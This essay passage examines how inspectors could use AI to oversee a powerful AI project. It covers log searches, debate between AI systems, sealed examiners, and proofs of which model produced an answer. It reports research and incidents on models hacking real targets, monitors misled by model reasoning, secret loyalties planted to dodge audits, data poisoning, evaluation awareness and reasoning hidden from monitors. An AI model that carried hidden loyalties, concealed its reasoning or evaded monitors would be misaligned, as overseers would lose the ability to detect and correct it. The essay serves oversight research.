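AI systems leave written records of their work, so the project can keep every instruction its AI received, every file it opened and every command it ran. The inspectors could have their own AI search all the records instead of reading a sample. They would supply the logs and describe what they were looking for. A fast, simple filter would discard most records, a more capable AI would read the rest, and the inspectors would get a short list with the relevant passages marked.

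Anthropic ran searches like this in 2026, after its models broke into other organizations' computers. The models had been taking security tests that required them to hack an invented target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

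The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Five inspectors who each read a hundred transcripts a day would need more than 2,600 years to read them all, so AI makes searches possible that people could never do alone.

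In July, however, the problem was missing transcripts, not reading speed. Anthropic had left some out of the search, and noticed only because an outsider had asked for material. The project's inspectors should therefore not let the director decide which logs to search. They need a list of every computer that runs the AI, and a way to check it against outside evidence such as electricity use. Outsiders may also notice things in the same material that insiders miss. In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehavior that the company's own assessment had not caught.

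A search can't be complete if records are missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off safety filters for roughly 50,000 people from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also stopped flagged messages from being logged, so none reached a reviewer. Anyone who searched only the flags would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The raw transcripts still existed, which is a good reason to require the project to keep transcripts as well as flags.

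Even with complete records, the inspectors would see only a tiny part of them. If the first filter flagged about 1.9 percent of a million daily tasks, the same share as Anthropic's did, the second AI would have about 19,000 records to read each day. The inspectors can read 500, so the AI would have to dismiss more than 97 percent of the flagged records without human review.

Such a search could deter the director even if it were quite poor. In the inspection game, where he would lose nine times as much if caught as he stood to gain, inspectors who checked everything needed only a one in ten chance of recognizing a violation. But they would have to know roughly how good the search was. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still have a 6 percent chance of finding those four. For stronger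 evidence, the inspectors could plant 100 invented violations in the logs. If the search found them all, they could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than three in a hundred violations of that kind, though the director's real violations might be of another kind.

An AI that reads another AI's reasoning can also be misled by it. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site from which programmers install code. It had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The company had made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.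 It now says that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic's analysis suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from other computers, one at a time and without the surrounding reasoning. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so in about 1 percent of cases during the incident. The inspectors could therefore have one AI read the full record and another read only the actions and their results, then look closely at cases where the two disagreed.

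To investigate the budget negotiator's complaint, the inspectors could search the logs for every task that touched her government's servers or used wording from her colleagues' messages. This would work well for finding an order that the director had not hidden, but it would find nothing if he had run the task on a computer that kept no log.

### Having two AI systems argue

A search can turn up a suspicious record, but the director will have an explanation, and the inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is true. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to judge such claims. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable human judge decides which is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

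An inspector with time to check only one payment could still settle a dispute between two AIs about the total of 1,024 payments. Suppose the project's AI reports a total and an opposing AI disputes it. The first AI must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after ten rounds, a single payment remains, and the inspector looks it up. If the original total was wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong in every round, so an honest opponent can always lead the inspector to an error.

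Many arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest AI might construct a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. They have proposed forms of debate that might reduce the problem, but this work is so far mostly theoretical.

The judge in the first experiment was a very simple program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw random pixels and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one.

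In both experiments the debaters could show the judge evidence the judge lacked. Debate has been less reliable when everyone has the same material. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about Covid-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer only half the time, lowered it by 1.3 percent.

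*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests on little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers also tried AI judges, and the figures below come from tests in which they did not tell those judges what to believe beforehand.

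| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People clearly improved, but they were still wrong 42 percent of the time, which is far too often for a panel deciding whether to recommend a director's dismissal. People who heard from a single AI adviser did not improve, with 51.3 percent right beforehand and 48.8 percent afterwards. Inspectors who hear only from the project's AI would be in a similar position. The results for AI judges were mixed, so the inspectors should be careful about letting a cheaper AI judge the debates for them.

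Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, though this was a new analysis of answers they had already collected. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. In panels of copies of one AI model, outnumbered members gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. The inspectors might therefore do better to vote before they talk to each other.

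### When debate helps

In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a second criticized them, and a weaker AI judged whether they were correct. Criticism helped in three of five pairings of models, those where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge was much less likely to check anything once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so inspectors might get most of the benefit from a single good critique.

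Critics can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether it earned a reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only because the researchers limited each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. If overseers used a critic like that, an innocent director would need protection from it.

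The gap in ability between judge and debaters matters too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape the other's oversight. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

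| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden saboteur in a group (the party game Mafia) | 13.5% |
| Spotting a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume that the overseers use the best available chain of AI systems, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one and, if it passes, relies on it to check the next. Success fell further as the capability gap grew. Debate did best because stronger judges were harder to fool, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. But a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, so debate's 51.7 percent is only slightly better than chance. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and note that advanced systems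 might work together to deceive the judge.

None of these tests involved superhuman AI. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, which is some support for the idea that honesty helps a debater. But a model's beliefs can be false, and a small advantage may disappear when the gap in ability is large.

For the Joint AI Project, debate would probably be most useful when the inspectors lack a fact they would understand if shown it. If the AI's memo on where to build a data center left out the cheapest site, an opposing AI with access to the same files could point this out and quote the document that lists the site, and the inspectors could check the quotation. Debate would help them much less if the two AIs disagreed about a strategy that no person could evaluate.

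### Examining secrets without revealing them

An opposing AI needs access to the project's files, and the director will object that the AI's user might publish or steal what it finds. Unlike a human inspector, who would remember any secrets, an AI can be erased after it examines a file and reports a conclusion, so the organization could in principle let the AI see material it would never show to a person.

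*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype that lets an outside party ask questions about a private codebase. An AI examiner reads the code and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer conveys at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions allows at most 80 bits to leak. That is enough to establish whether a program does what its owner claims, but far too little to copy the program.

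In a trial on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, the system checked whether the code matched the paper. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, it correctly returned "no" every time. It was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three of the questions, such as whether the code was good enough for everyday use, did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed when Rowstron swapped the paper. A member state that saw only the one-word verdict could not tell that the judgement was close.

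The prototype did not fully protect the code, either. The examiner is supposed to run in a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into, but Rowstron only simulated one. The examiner also sent material to an outside company's AI model, because models small enough to run in the enclave were not good enough. The owner of the code could also hide instructions to the examiner in the files. The system cannot reliably prevent this, but it keeps signed evidence of what the examiner read, so someone might discover the trick later.

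In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used real enclaves to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions Google could not see. The testers could not see the model's weights. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending in its secrets, each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The chip encrypts everything in its memory and releases only the agreed results. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, supplied one set of questions, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another.

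Tests like this could help inspectors considerably, because a developer cannot prepare a model for questions the developer has never seen. But inspectors would still have to trust the chip's maker and the computer's owner not to collude against them. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the computers, and its services also verified the chip's report. Some of Google's software was also closed to the testers. The Joint AI Project's inspectors should insist on computers that the developer does not own. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests down more than the computing does, which suggests that member states should settle the terms in the treaty rather than before each inspection.

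Several related ideas are still proposals. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) suggests publishing the results of enclave tests in a public register, so that users can confirm they are talking to a model that passed. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes publishing verdicts on private source code, and warns that what a verdict means depends on the test. Unlike a mathematical proof, which can show that a program meets its specification, a trial run shows only that nothing went wrong that time.

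Governments could also use a confidential examiner to enforce a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that software screen everything going into and out of a data center's AI systems for banned uses, and estimates that this would take one to two years to develop. One difficulty is ensuring that no traffic bypasses the software. Another is wording the ban, since software can recognize "anything about cybersecurity" more easily than "offensive hacking". The other governments would also want to check the flagged messages, which might be the most secret.

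In the negotiator's case, her government could ask a sealed examiner whether the project's AI had opened any file from certain servers in a particular month. An answer of "true" would reveal none of the project's research and might be enough for the panel to demand the full records.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A director could also keep a well-behaved model for inspectors and use another for his own purposes. A cryptographic proof can show that the approved model wrote a particular answer, which checking the model's fingerprint alone cannot do. The project publishes a fingerprint of the model and attaches to an answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it from a given prompt. The inspectors can check the proof without rerunning the model.

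Solberg (2026) demonstrated this in *Sable* for models with about 32 billion weights. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text, but an ordinary processor could check the proof in under a minute. Repeated proofs would gradually reveal the weights, so the method suits only models whose weights are already public. The proof also applies to a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. In one test, that version chose the same next word or word fragment as the original only 86 percent of the time. The proof would cover the project's answers only if the project ran the simplified version.

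According to Solberg, Anthropic's system FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them, but by default each proof covers only one word or word fragment. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove answers from models as companies run them. To save work, the system checks a random selection of the calculations, and at its default settings a company could skip almost half of them every time and still pass. Song tested it mainly on small models. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged that the proofs needed more research. The November results are a real advance, but nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models in everyday use.

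Checking only a sample of answers may make proofs practical even if they require a lot of computing. If proving which model produced an answer takes 50 times as much computing as the answer itself, proving one answer in a thousand would add only 5 percent to the project's computing. If the inspectors chose the sample after the project had given its answers, this would expose a director who routinely used the wrong model, though probably not one who did so once. A proof also cannot show that the answer is true, or that no other model is running elsewhere.

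### How much of this overseers use

Most overseers are far from using AI like this. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and in September 2025 it announced that up to 6,000 of them would receive it. In 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented AI tools to help with research and drafting amendments. Brazil's federal audit court has come close to the complete search described above. Since 2017 its system Alice has scanned new public tenders every day and alerted auditors to suspicious ones. But tenders are public documents written by people, and none of these tools examines the records of another AI.

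In July 2026 Forethought proposed several ways to close the gap in the United States. Besides automatic alerts to a court or congressional committee, it wants the law to treat logs of the government's AI use as official records. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so if the government keeps no logs either, there may be nothing to search. Forethought would also give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security, and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until legislators defunded it in 1995.

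Forethought thinks these ideas are practical partly because Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year and can attach new rules to them. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* urges Congress to improve its own ability to gather information. A legislature that waits until it needs these tools may have no staff who know how to use them. The Joint AI Project's member states could avoid this by paying for the overseers' AI, and for people to run it, from the day the project opens.

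### Deferring too readily to the machine

Better tools might make the inspectors less careful. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's advice when they should question it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch for events in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of the events. Among students who had an aid, only 59 percent noticed an event when the aid failed to flag it. Inspectors could easily make the same mistake when their search turns up nothing unusual.

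Expertise gives people only partial protection against bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

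However, people do not always trust a computer more than a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported experiments in the Netherlands, including one with more than a thousand civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. Inspectors could still defer too much to both.

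Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, to keep the staff alert and measure how many they miss. The overseers' AI could similarly give the inspectors a false all-clear from time to time, and tell them afterwards. The inspectors could also write down their own view of a case before seeing the AI's, as radiologists can with a scan. And each day they could read 50 records chosen at random from those the AI had dismissed. This would take a tenth of their reading time and let them estimate how often the AI overlooked the more common violations.

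## Whether the overseers' AI can be trusted and kept strong enough

Spot checks and planted errors can reveal that the inspectors' AI makes mistakes. They are much less useful if the AI is secretly working for the director, because it could report every violation the inspectors planted and overlook only his. The main objection to AI-assisted oversight is therefore that the inspectors would be relying on a machine they may understand no better, instead of on the director's word.

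### Where the inspectors would get their AI

An oversight body could not afford to train a leading AI model. If the Joint AI Project had the only strong systems, its inspectors would have to borrow one from it or use a weaker one.

Davidson and colleagues call it exclusive access when a few people can use far more powerful AI than anyone else. They expect the number of top projects to shrink as training costs rise, as AI that does AI research helps the leading project extend its lead, and as governments merge projects for security. Access may also narrow inside each project. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, only a few leaders might still use them. Those leaders could hide how strong the models were by telling them to do badly on tests.

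Merging national efforts into one international project would create much of this problem from the start. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single dominant project would know far more than any outsider about building and detecting hidden loyalties in AI, so outsiders could not audit it competently. Its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems running them might be compromised too.

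### Secret loyalty

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think a project's leaders are most likely to create one, although an employee or a foreign government might also try. In 2025 they judged that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very hard because it would take a lot of technical work.

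That protection weakens once AI does the work. A director whose AI staff openly obey only him could order them to build a successor that obeys him in secret. That system could pass the loyalty on to the next one, and the inspectors might eventually borrow one of its descendants. The borrowed system could serve him without lying to the inspectors, by doing slightly worse work for them than it did for him.

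Researchers plant hidden dispositions in models to test whether anyone can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed objective. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it.

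Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty closer to the kind Davidson and colleagues fear. They trained small models to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only with users who already seemed inclined that way. The three main models did this in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most one in 40 similar conversations without the trigger. With other users, they behaved almost exactly as they had before the training.

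Lamerton and Roger then questioned these models and four variants in five ways. When the questioner didn't know whom the model served, none of 3,150 attempts exposed the loyalty, even if the questioner knew what triggered it. An automated auditing agent did no better. When the questioner knew the politician's name, the most successful method exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts.

That last figure is more encouraging than it looks, because it is a rate per answer, not per audit. Someone who asked 30 questions would have received five revealing answers. The Joint AI Project's inspectors could also start with the director's name, the obvious choice, and then try his deputies and the 20 member governments. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for and removed false alarms by hand, which inspectors could not do as easily. Their models were also small, and the loyalty was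 narrow. A more capable AI might hide a loyalty better, although a loyalty that affected more of its decisions would give inspectors more chances to notice it.

### How far behind a checker can be

Inspectors who did not want to borrow the project's AI could download a model and run it themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

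Those comparisons are with models that companies have released. In late 2026 the leading companies also have stronger models that only their own staff and a few outside testers can use, so the inspectors' true lag would be longer. There seems to be no public measurement of this gap, so it is hard to know how much longer.

A lag of a few months also matters more as progress speeds up. If AI improves twice as fast, a checker five months behind is missing what used to be ten months of progress. Tom Davidson has estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and colleagues compare that to the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a 2019 model that often drifted off topic within a paragraph.

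How far the overseers' AI can safely lag behind the organization's depends on the task. Lean's kernel can check a proof by an AI of any ability, but in the games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers well behind their opponent usually failed to find a flaw planted in a program. An old model might therefore be good enough to match payments to invoices but useless for judging a new training method. Extra computing can partly make up for a weaker model. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor watching a stronger AI caught more when it reasoned for longer, especially if it could read the stronger AI's reasoning.

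Weak models have the advantage of being less able to deceive anyone. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues therefore treated GPT-3.5 as trustworthy and had it screen programs written by the stronger GPT-4 and pass the most suspicious ones to people. The inspectors could similarly use a strong AI they did not fully trust for difficult searches, and an older one to monitor it.

### Access, computing and staff

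The member states could write three rights into the treaty to keep the inspectors' AI from falling too far behind.

The inspectors would need the same version of the model that the director uses, on the day he starts using it. Companies often give their staff less restricted versions than the public gets. A restricted version might refuse to look for security flaws, which an inspector may want it to do. The model should also run on the inspectors' own computers, or the director could read their questions.

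The inspectors would need enough computing power, because the same model can be much less capable without it. When OpenAI gave its o1 model more computing power for each answer, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to about 80 percent. The treaty should guarantee the inspectors a share of the project's computing power rather than a fixed number of chips. If they started with 5 percent of the chips and the project doubled its total every year, a fixed number would leave them with 0.6 percent after three years.

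The overseers would also need engineers who do not work for the director and who have access to the training data, the training code and the history of changes to it. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to have the latest research on detecting hidden loyalties, and AI strong enough to extend that research.

None of these rights ensures that the model is loyal. If the director had planted a loyalty in the project's AI, the inspectors' copy would have it too, and a matching fingerprint would only confirm that they had received the compromised model.

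### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Even an honest and capable checker needs something to examine. Today it can often read a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes as it works through a task. Guan and colleagues found that monitors do better with this text than when they see only the model's actions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes a May 2026 study based partly on 25 expert interviews. The institute concluded that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems, but it also identified more than twenty ways they could degrade.

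By December some of that had happened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate, rough estimate for a broader set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

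Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI had found them surprisingly bad at this, which it called good news. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

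Developers cannot easily reverse these changes, because the first comes partly from making models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) links it to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The better a model predicts, the more it can work out without writing down its reasoning. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect, while later training can increase its control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and this control imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with pretraining and asks every leading company to publish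 its own figures.

Monitoring works fairly well for now. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that the AI systems in recent incidents left plenty of evidence and were poor at hiding it. In one case, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. AISI also finds monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

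For the Joint AI Project, the loss would mainly affect evidence about motive. If the AI opened the messages of the budget negotiator's colleagues, overseers could still learn this from the logs, but they might no longer be able to tell whether it was carrying out the director's wishes or pursuing an aim of its own.

Developers may be able to train models to reason readably. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their answers. Three test models that earlier training had made harder to monitor then became easier to monitor. Nobody has shown that this would work on a superhuman AI, and a developer in a hurry might skip it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that developers should not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. The member states could enforce that by refusing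 to let the project use any model that failed a monitoring test, but they would have to accept a less capable AI.

### Separate suppliers and audits of training

If several projects have AI of similar strength, inspectors can use one project's AI to check another's. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers. They add that the suppliers must not all depend on AI from the same project, because a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to every product.

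The way the inspectors' AI is trained can also undermine its independence. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model developed the same preference, but only when both had started from the same base model. The inspectors' AI should therefore be built on a different base model from the project's. If a joint project had absorbed all its rivals, the inspectors would have no other developer to get one from. The project's members could keep an outside developer in business or pay a second team to train a smaller model separately. Either option would be expensive and give up some of the security they had hoped to gain by merging.

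Inspectors could also examine how the project made its AI. Tests of a finished model are becoming harder to interpret because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Inspecting the training data avoids this problem. Lamerton and Roger had an AI read random samples of 100 training conversations, and it could identify planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common.

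A sample that small would probably miss planted documents if they were rarer. Other researchers have found that about 250 documents can teach a model a simple hidden response to a fixed phrase. If the project had hidden 250 such documents among ten million, a sample of 100 would have a 0.25 percent chance of including one, so the inspectors' AI would have to read everything. But the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted took far more training than a fixed response did, so more sophisticated loyalties may leave more evidence in the data.

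Davidson and colleagues also suggest that different teams control different stages of training, that several people review all the code, and that the project fingerprint each model as soon as training ends. A director would then need help from several people to plant a loyalty in a model, and any of them might report him. This protection depends on the project keeping human staff in these jobs.

### AI that obeys the law before its user

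Developers could instead build AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Davidson and colleagues want similar rules, including one against helping to insert secret loyalties, because doing so may not be illegal in itself.

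An AI like this could help both the project and its inspectors. It would refuse to read the messages of the negotiator's colleagues, and it would answer inspectors truthfully if the treaty required the project to do so. The member states would have to specify which law it follows, because their laws conflict.

Vague laws are a greater difficulty. An AI has to decide what to do when the director and the governing board disagree about what the treaty allows. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader could use a powerful AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the other systems would accept, including a loophole no human official would take seriously. The treaty could tell the AI to stop and ask a tribunal when it was unsure. This would be slow, but it would keep the director from deciding the question himself.

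An AI with a secret loyalty would also claim to obey the law, so inspectors would have to audit that claim like any other. Requiring AIs to obey the law therefore cannot replace audits.

### Who checks the checker

Each of these remedies could itself fail, so inspectors can never be certain that their AI is trustworthy. If a second AI tests the first, something has to test the second, and so on without end. Human institutions have the same problem, since auditors have other auditors and courts have appeal courts, but nobody concludes that auditing is pointless. Inspectors need only make it unlikely that the director will get away with an abuse.

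The chain can also end in a check that inspectors can do without AI, such as adding up payments, comparing a fingerprint or opening a file. Where no such check exists, they can use several AI checkers, which help as long as they do not all fail for the same reason.

Models from different companies may share many of the same faults. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially alike, even across companies. Such similarities could let a director fool several checkers with the same trick, though they do not imply that the checkers share a loyalty.

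He could also search for such a trick if he had copies of all the checkers. The false Collatz disproof showed that even unrelated faults can let the same error through. The inspectors should therefore keep at least one of their checkers away from the project and replace it from time to time.

Using several AI checkers helps most when a person can confirm what they find. Suppose the inspectors have three AI systems search the logs for messages from the negotiator's colleagues, and two of the systems are loyal to the director. The third only needs to point to the right file, and an inspector can open it. But if the three disagree about whether the project's strategy is safe, the inspectors can't check the answer by opening a file. They would have to decide which AI to believe, and might well side with the two that are deceiving them.

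## Whether a finding can still stop the organization

Suppose the inspectors establish and report that the Joint AI Project's director ordered its AI to read the messages of the budget negotiator's colleagues. Their report will matter only if the member states can then act against him in a way he cannot ignore. Rost worries that overseers of a superhuman AI would not know when to impose a sanction, but even a governing board that knows when to act may find that its orders have no effect.

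### What each sanction relies on

A sanction works because the organization needs something that somebody else can take away. Different sanctions depend on different needs, and AI would weaken some of these needs much sooner than others.

| Sanction | What the organization must need | If AI does the work and earns the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Legitimacy, meaning the goodwill of staff, customers and governments | Few staff are left to resign in protest, and customers may have no other supplier |
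| Withheld funds | Its members' money | It can live on what it sells |
| Dismissal of the director | Staff who will obey his successor | It matters more whom the AI obeys |
| Court orders | Territory where police can reach its buildings, accounts and people | Little changes until the AI can resist or evade the police |
| Withdrawal of members | Their money, approval, land and chip factories | Land and chips still matter |
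| Shutdown | Electricity and working chips | Little changes, unless copies of the AI run elsewhere |

The project would probably stop needing staff first, and then its members' money. Charles I of England needed Parliament's consent for most new taxes, but from 1629 he raised money in other ways and ruled without a parliament for eleven years. He recalled it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. If the project costs 100 a year to run and its AI earns 300, members who withhold their contributions will barely inconvenience the director. They could still ask courts to freeze the project's bank accounts, but they could no longer stop it simply by voting down a budget.

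The organization would depend on physical supplies for longer. Cutting off its electricity would take effect within days, because data centers usually store little fuel for their backup generators. A project with its own power plant would still need fuel. Cutting off new chips would take much longer to have an effect, since the project would keep the ones it has. If a tenth of those failed in a year while better software doubled the output of each of the rest, the project could do 1.8 times as much work after a year under embargo as it could before.

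All of these measures require a government able and willing to use force. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of developer to escape control, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can seize it if it becomes too strong. The Joint AI Project's host country could also send in the police, but only if the member states write an exception into the treaty, because treaties often forbid the police to enter an international organization's premises without its consent.

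Members might still hesitate to close the project, because by then they would need it too. Suppose they would lose 30 units of value in medical research and defense work by closing it, while the director's spying does them 10 units of harm. They would probably tolerate the spying, and the director could work that out. Members could make a more believable threat if they were able to take away something smaller, such as the director's access to the newest model for a month, and lose only 2 units themselves.

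### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed the decision within five days. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors had no vote, and the board's six members owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. Four of them dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

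By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computers. It had already offered Altman a job and assured the employees that there were places for them too. Investors also pressed for his return. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four who had voted against Altman, signed the letter. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that kept only one of the four.

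In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Helen Toner, who lost her board seat, said that board members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events. If Toner is right, the board had trouble obtaining information as well as enforcing its decision.

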